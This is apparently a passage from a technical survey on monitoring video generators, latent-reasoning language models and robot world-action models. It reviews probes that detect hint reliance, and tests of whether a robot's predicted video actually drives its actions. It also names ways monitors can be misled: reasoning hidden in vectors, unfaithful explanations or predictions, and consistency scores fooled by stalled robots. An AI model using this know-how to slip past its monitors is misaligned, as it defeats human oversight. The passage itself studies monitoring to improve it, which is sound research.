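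A missing or wrong picture is much weaker evidence. Three of the models often answered questions about a pronoun correctly, but V-Lens drew the right object for both sentences in a test pair only 2% to 11% of the time. Training the hidden states to produce the right pictures raised this to between 86% and 94%, but changed the model that the pictures were supposed to reveal. The pictures were also only weakly linked to the answers. In a test about objects that change, such as bread in a toaster, training HunyuanImage-3.0 on correct pictures raised its accuracy from 40.0% to 50.8%, but training it on wrong pictures also raised it, to 47.5%.

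Braun and colleagues did not test any video generators. V-Lens uses a model's internal states from the text it is processing, and in a model like Wan the only text is the prompt. Adapting V-Lens to show why a mouse in a video turned left would require a different way to select and insert those states.

### Monitoring reasoning without words

Some language models now reason by passing a few vectors from step to step instead of writing words. A diffusion model passes on its latent in a similar way, so these language models can help show how much a monitor loses when reasoning isn't written in words. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov measured this loss in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026). They compared versions of a one-billion-parameter language model with no reasoning, written reasoning and two kinds of latent reasoning (CODI and SIM-CoT).

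The models answered each question with and without a hint in which the user suggested the correct answer. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The team had first trained the models to rely on such hints, so this reliance was partly artificial.

A probe on the activations at the answer was the best monitor for most models and tasks. Written reasoning helped in maths because a model that copied the hint often contradicted its own working. The answer disagreed with the last calculation in 79% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 4% of cases where it had not. On general-knowledge questions, where a model can write plausible support for almost any option, the rates of a comparable mismatch were 26% and 7%, respectively.

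For maths questions, translating the latent vectors into words worked about as well as written reasoning. For general questions, the translations were mostly unreadable, and a decoder trained specifically for SIM-CoT produced the same empty phrase about "People" every time. The probes also had trouble with new kinds of general questions. The table gives their area under the curve on datasets they were not trained on, with the change from the original dataset in brackets.

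| Reasoning | New maths problems | New general questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
| Written | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| Latent, CODI | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. They studied one small language model and did not test video models directly, but the same design would work for video. A researcher could generate a maze clip twice from the same starting noise, once with a route in the prompt and once without, and train a probe to detect when the written route had changed the clip.

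### Access and few-step models

Every method in this section requires access to the model while it runs, which users of a commercial service lack. Outside auditors would depend on the company to decode the partly denoised video or run the probes for them.

Developers also distil models, training them to produce a clip in far fewer steps. The distilled version of HunyuanVideo-1.5 uses eight, so a quarter of the denoising is over by the end of step 2. The verifier's top choices in this model succeeded 1.8 times as often as random seeds on 4 × 4 mazes and 1.3 times as often on 8 × 8 mazes, compared with 2.2 and 5.5 times in Wan2.2. The model also broke the rules in 77.5% of its failures on the smallest mazes, compared with 32.5% for Wan2.2. Newman and colleagues suspect that distillation caused these weaker results, but they compared two different models rather than one model before and after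 distillation.

Fewer steps may weaken probes as well. When Esmati and colleagues ran Wan backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the video fairly well, but the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. (A model trained to take large steps might keep the signal, which they did not test.)

Methods that track changes between drafts need at least two drafts. *Speculative Forcing for Efficient Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) saves time by freezing parts of a video once their drafts stop changing, so it has to use a different test at the first step. In a one-step model, the first clean estimate is the finished video, so a monitor can read only the activations before the video appears.

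## Agents that predict video before they act

Monitoring a robot's plan by watching a video works only if the robot does what the video shows. This problem arises most directly with world-action models, which are robot control models that learn to predict both future video and the robot's actions. Given camera images and an instruction, such a model produces an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands that the robot carries out before the model decides again. Many of these models also generate a clip of how the scene should change as the robot carries out the commands. How far a monitor can rely on that clip depends on how it is connected to the commands.

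### Three places for the video

In a video-first design, the model generates the clip, and then an inverse dynamics model works out which actions would produce the movement in it. Leaving out the robot's joint readings, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, write this as

p(v, a | o, g) = p(v | o, g) · p(a | o, v)

Here o is what the robot has observed so far, g is the instruction, v is the future video and a is the actions. The last factor does not include the instruction, so the instruction can affect the actions only through the video. If someone asks for the red cup, the arm can reach for it only because the video shows it doing so. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a less strict version in which the last factor is p(a | o, g, v), so the instruction can also affect the actions without passing through the video.

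*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) presents a strict video-first system called VERA. Its video model has 14 billion parameters and no action output. A separate program measures how each pixel moves between one generated frame and the next. The inverse dynamics model has learned a matrix J_p for each pixel p, which describes how that pixel moves when the robot makes a small movement δa. To find the action, it looks for the δa that best explains the motion in the clip:

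minimise Σ_p ‖J_p δa − m_p‖² + λ ‖δa‖²

where m_p is the motion of pixel p, and the term with λ discourages large actions. The robot carries out the actions for the first few frames, takes new pictures and generates a new clip. A viewer of the clip therefore sees the same frames that determine the movement.

A joint design models p(v, a | o, g) without splitting it into two factors. It denoises the video and the actions together, with attention linking them. At each step the actions can draw on the partly denoised video, but the video is not finished until the actions are. The finished clip is therefore a second output, and it is compatible with the actions only as far as the model learned in training to make them match.

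The remaining design uses video prediction as a training exercise and skips it at run time. The model learns to predict video so that its internal features z capture how scenes change, but it then acts on

p(a | o, g) = p(a | z(o, g))

No future video appears in this formula, and the robot moves without generating any.

### Skipping the video at run time

Yuan and colleagues wanted to know whether robots benefit from predicting video while they work, or only from having learned to predict it. Their model, Fast-WAM, joins the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 to a 1-billion-parameter action network. During training, it learns to predict 32 actions and the accompanying video. Both predictions can use the current camera image, but an attention mask prevents the action predictions from using the future video. At run time, the video network processes only the current image, in a single pass,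 and the action network then denoises the actions in ten steps.

The team compared Fast-WAM with variants built from the same networks. The table gives success rates in percent on two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin (which requires two arms) and LIBERO.

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no video at run time | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Joint video and actions | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Video first | 91.3 | 98.0 |
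| Fast-WAM without video training | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Skipping video prediction at run time made little difference to performance, but removing video from training clearly reduced it. On a real robot folding a towel, the version trained without video succeeded 10% of the time, far less often than the others. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per decision, compared with 810 for the version that predicts video first.

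Fast-WAM and the video-first version had similar averages but differed widely on some tasks. In RoboTwin's standard scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% of trials and the video-first version in 50%. Fast-WAM placed a computer mouse on a pad in 83% of trials and the video-first version in 97%. Yuan and colleagues trained the versions separately, so run-time video may not have caused these differences, but the similar averages don't rule out that it affected what the robot did.

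Fast-WAM gives a monitor no predicted video to watch. A developer could still run the video network to produce a clip alongside the actions, but the attention mask prevents that clip from influencing them.

### When run-time prediction matters

Six months later, *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested the same design under less familiar conditions. It compared a joint model with a Fast-WAM model. The two had the same networks, data and training budget, and differed only in whether the attention mask let the actions draw on the future video. The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO and a modified version of it.

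| Test | Future video at run time | No future video |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| Changes to camera, lighting, layout and so on | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| Only ten demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| New tasks, no examples | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| New tasks, example videos without actions | 69.90 | 5.90 |

The models performed about equally well under familiar conditions, as Yuan and colleagues had found, but their performance differed under unfamiliar ones. The gap was largest when the training data included videos of the new tasks without the matching actions. Both video networks could learn from those videos, but only the model that used the predicted future to choose its actions could make much use of what its video network had learned. Zhou and colleagues also point to Faster-WAM, another 2026 system, whose developers stress that using a predicted future at run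 time helps robots cope with changes in their surroundings.

In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap. They trained models on DROID, a large collection of real robot demonstrations, and tested them in places the models had not seen. In simulation, the video-first model succeeded in 96.7% of trials and Fast-WAM in 9.2%. On real robots, the figures were 80.0% and 13.3%. Fast-WAM sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right object after missing it once. When it had to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three. The gap was much smaller on a version of LIBERO with controlled changes, at 51.6% against 44.5%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the training data and the test.

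Zhou and colleagues found that a capable robot doesn't have to finish generating the video that a monitor would watch. They stopped the trained joint model's video network after different numbers of denoising steps, while the action network completed all ten of its own. With one video step, the actions drew on a "future" that was still pure noise, yet the model beat the one without a future by 8.2 to 89.8 percentage points, depending on the test. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points.

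The noise is useful because, in that one pass, the video network begins to compute what the future frames should contain, and the action network reads the resulting activations. When the team trained versions with zeros in place of the noise, success on new tasks fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. They suggest this is because the video network had learned to process noise, not zeros, in its original training. Simple-WAM, their system based on this finding, takes 74.7 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 286.9 for the joint model, and outperformed it on most of their tests.

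A developer could decode the clean estimate from Simple-WAM's single pass. But like other early estimates, it could show several possible movements at once, while the robot makes only one of them.

iWAM also makes a single pass through the video network, but ties it to one particular future. In a flow-matching model, each sample of random noise leads to one particular clip. During training, iWAM converts the video of a demonstration back into the noise that would have produced it, then runs the network forward once from that noise. The action network learns the demonstrated actions from the activations in this forward pass. At run time, iWAM starts from fresh random noise and never generates the clip. It succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated trials, and a version with a faster action network succeeded in 85.0% of the trials on real robots.

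Kapoor and colleagues found evidence that the conversion is necessary for varied data. A simpler version that used unrelated noise during training, much as Simple-WAM does, fitted the DROID actions poorly, although it did about as well as iWAM on the modified LIBERO tests. The conversion may also help a monitor. In one comparison, the team used iWAM's video network to generate an approximate future in a single step, based the actions on it, and achieved a 92.5% success rate. A developer could use the same step to preview the future that iWAM's noise represents, which would take some extra computing time. The developer would still need to test whether iWAM's actions follow that preview.

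### One frame, three seconds ahead

*GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that generates only one future frame at a time. About every three seconds, a background process predicts the latent of a frame roughly three seconds ahead. The action network uses this latent for about four action chunks of 0.8 seconds each, and takes 48 milliseconds to produce each chunk. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the agent succeeded 72.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a version that used video prediction only during training.

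The robot doesn't need its prediction decoded into a picture, but researchers can decode it for display. In their examples, the picture has the correct scene layout but coarser textures. A sharper prediction doesn't seem to help the robot, which succeeded 71.2% of the time with one denoising step and 71.5% with ten.

The team also tested whether the predicted frame affects the actions. When they replaced the frame's latent features with zeros in a slightly simpler version of the model, the success rate fell from 71.5% to 61.6%, lower than that of the version trained without a predicted frame. They also replaced small patches of the predicted frame with the matching parts of the current image. The actions changed most when the patch covered the point of contact, such as the gripper at the edge of a cabinet door.

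This is good evidence that the actions depend on the predicted frame. It doesn't show that the robot would go to a different destination if the frame showed one. To test that, a researcher would have to swap in a different prediction, such as one showing the cup on the left shelf instead of the right, and see where the arm puts the cup.

### When the video succeeds and the actions fail

Even if the video does determine the actions, they may not achieve what it shows. VERA succeeded on 60% of simple real-robot tasks, such as pushing or picking up a named object. In the failed attempts, its predicted videos consistently showed the task being completed, and the error arose when the system translated the video into actions. VERA's inverse dynamics model, which does this translation, succeeded in 94% of trials with a simulated arm. A more conventional one, which inferred actions directly from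 pairs of frames, never succeeded with the same video model. A monitor could not have told from the first clip of each trial which inverse dynamics model was more reliable.

Joint models can have the same problem, as Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, found in September. They fine-tuned Cosmos3, a model that generates video and actions together, on demonstrations from a robot arm. At four points during this training, they ran 100 trials from 20 starting situations. In each, they compared two videos:

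- **The imagined video** is the clip that Cosmos3 generated along with its actions.
- **The predicted result** comes from Ctrl-World, a separate model that receives the starting pictures and the actions and predicts what those actions would do.

A classifier then judged from the last frame of each video whether the task was complete. As training went on, the share judged complete rose from 18% to 50% for imagined videos but stayed between 6% and 13% for predicted results.

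By the end, the gap was 41 percentage points. Since the trials were paired, at least 41 of the 100 must have had both an imagined success and a predicted failure. A monitor that approved actions whenever the imagined video showed success would have approved all of these.

Both figures are model predictions, however, and no robot moved in this test. Cosmos3 generated one video, Ctrl-World generated the other, and a classifier labeled both. The low success rate of the actions may partly reflect errors in Ctrl-World's video or the classifier's labels. The fine-tuned model later succeeded in 43.4% of trials on the real robot, averaged over four tasks. The trials may not be directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the predicted results were too pessimistic. The experiment is strong evidence that the two predictions disagree, but weaker evidence of how often the imagined video was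 wrong.

Qiao and colleagues used the disagreement to improve the actions. Their reinforcement learning rewards a sequence of action chunks according to

reward = −λ₁ · D(imagined video, predicted result) − λ₂ · D(final predicted frame, goal picture)

where D is the average squared difference between pixels, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two terms. The first term applies to every chunk and the second only to the last. Training changes only the part of Cosmos3 that produces actions. The video part and Ctrl-World stay fixed, so the model can't earn a higher reward simply by learning to imagine videos that are easier to match.

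The next table gives the real robot's success rates in percent, over 30 to 90 trials per task, before and after the reinforcement learning. The last column gives the rates for π0.5, a leading robot model that turns pictures and instructions into actions without predicting video.

| Task | Before | After | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a laptop | 22.0 | 68.0 | 56.7 |
| Put the named toy duck in a basket | 95.0 | 100.0 | 85.0 |
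| Push a T-shaped block into position | 23.3 | 48.9 | 33.3 |
| Stack four cups | 33.3 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| Average | 43.4 | 75.1 | 61.4 |

Unlike the earlier figures, these come from a real robot, and the improvement is large. But they measure whether the task succeeded, not whether the arm moved as the imagined video showed. The reward also included a picture of the goal, which could have improved the actions without making them follow the video more closely. Qiao and colleagues tested each reward term separately on the laptop task, but compared the results only in Ctrl-World's predictions.

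The reward kept rising throughout training, but the classifier's estimate of success peaked after about ten updates and then fell. The team suspects that the new actions had moved outside the range that Ctrl-World predicts well. Like any judge used as a reward, Ctrl-World is no longer an independent check on the actions after this training.

### Comparing the prediction with what happens

Ruan and colleagues compared predictions with real observations, although in simulated environments. After the robot carries out an action chunk, they calculate

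c = exp(−α · d(o_real, o_predicted))

where d is the squared difference between the latents of the observed and predicted pictures, and α is 0.1. A perfect prediction gives c = 1, and a larger mismatch gives a lower score. They call this action-state consistency. Suppose the model predicts that the gripper will lift a mug, but the gripper misses. The observed picture will show the mug still on the table, and c will fall.

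They tested a joint model, Cosmos-Policy, on RoboCasa and a video-first model, LingBot-VA, on RoboTwin. To compare tasks, they measured how far each attempt's average consistency score was from the usual score for that task. Successful attempts were generally more consistent than failed ones, with a difference in group averages of 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. A simple classifier using only the consistency score separated success from failure with an area under the curve of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA.

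These two areas are probably too high, because the team calculated them only on tasks where successful attempts had the higher average consistency. This excludes tasks where failed attempts had the higher average, and a robot's overseer wouldn't know in advance which tasks those are.

When a robot tries to turn on a tap, for example, failed attempts could be more consistent than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues found that in many such failures the robot had stopped making progress and the model predicted an almost motionless scene. They call this background collapse. If the arm hangs still beside the tap and the model predicts that it will stay there, the prediction is nearly perfect even though the robot has failed. A robot that turns the tap correctly produces movement that is harder to predict, so its consistency score may be lower.

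The team measured this by how much the latent changed over each prediction period. More change correlated with lower consistency (−0.47 for Cosmos-Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA). In the misleading failures, the amount of change dropped sharply as the attempt went on. A monitor could use the same measurement to avoid mistaking a stalled robot for a reliable one. It would treat high consistency as reassuring when the robot is moving normally, but check whether the task is finished when the robot is hardly moving.

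Ruan and colleagues also tried to choose better actions before the robot moves. The model generates eight candidate action chunks, each with its own predicted future. A program averages the eight futures and picks the candidate whose future is closest to the average. This raised the success rate by 0.7 percentage points on RoboCasa, to 67.3%, and by 2.8 points on RoboTwin, to 93.0%. The RoboCasa gain is well within chance, given 50 trials for each of 24 tasks, and the RoboTwin gain is also uncertain, with ten trials per task. The method will favour doing nothing if most of the candidates predict a motionless arm.

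### Stopping a robot before it moves

VERA calculates a robot's actions from a predicted video clip, so a monitor can reject a bad plan before the robot carries it out. For example, if the clip shows the arm pushing a glass off the table, the monitor can reject it before the matching actions are calculated. A clip that looks safe doesn't guarantee safe actions, however, because errors can occur when the clip is translated into actions.

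For a joint model, checking the actions themselves would be safer. The developer could give them to a separate model such as Ctrl-World and have the monitor watch the result it predicts. The same check could work for Fast-WAM, which generates no video, because Ctrl-World needs only the current pictures and the planned actions. A large difference between the joint model's video and Ctrl-World's prediction would be a reason to stop, even if both looked harmless. Qiao and colleagues used this difference for training. Its value as an alarm depends on how often Ctrl-World is wrong, and their results suggest it may be wrong often.

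Most world-action models also predict only a very short time ahead. According to Wang and colleagues, the predictions usually cover a single action chunk of about 0.8 to 1.6 seconds, in which the scene barely changes. A clip that shows an arm moving a bottle a few centimetres reveals little about where the bottle is going. GlanceWAM's frame shows more of the destination but not the path, so it could show the bottle standing safely in its place even if the arm would hit the edge of a shelf on the way.

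### Raising an alarm afterwards

A monitor can also compare the prediction with the camera images after each chunk and stop the robot if they differ too much. For example, if the model predicted that a drawer would open but it stayed shut, the robot should not try to put something into it. This check requires no understanding of the task, and it uses real observations instead of another model's evaluation.

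It comes too late for the chunk that caused the problem, so it can prevent a second mistake but may not prevent damage from the first, such as a broken glass. Ruan and colleagues' classifier used scores averaged over whole attempts, so its results don't show how early an alarm would have sounded. An operator would also need to choose a threshold, since a strict one would stop robots that are moving quickly and correctly, and a loose one would miss slow failures.

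The alarm also gives little evidence about whether the predicted video influenced the actions. A model could calculate its actions directly from the camera picture, separately generate an accurate video of their results, and never trigger the alarm. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make the same point about driving models that explain their decisions in words. An explanation can match the action perfectly even if the model chose the action another way. By their standard, changing a faithful explanation should change the action, so if someone changes "keep to the lane" to "turn right", the car should turn right.

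An accurate prediction can still be enough to keep a robot from knocking over a glass, but some important consequences aren't visible in video. VERA's developers note that their system can't reason about force from ordinary video. A gripper holding a glass too tightly may look the same as one holding it gently until the glass breaks.

An accurate video also doesn't reveal what a robot is trying to achieve. A robot carrying cleaning fluid towards a kettle might be clearing the worktop or about to pour the fluid into the kettle, and the video will look the same in both cases until the robot tips the bottle.
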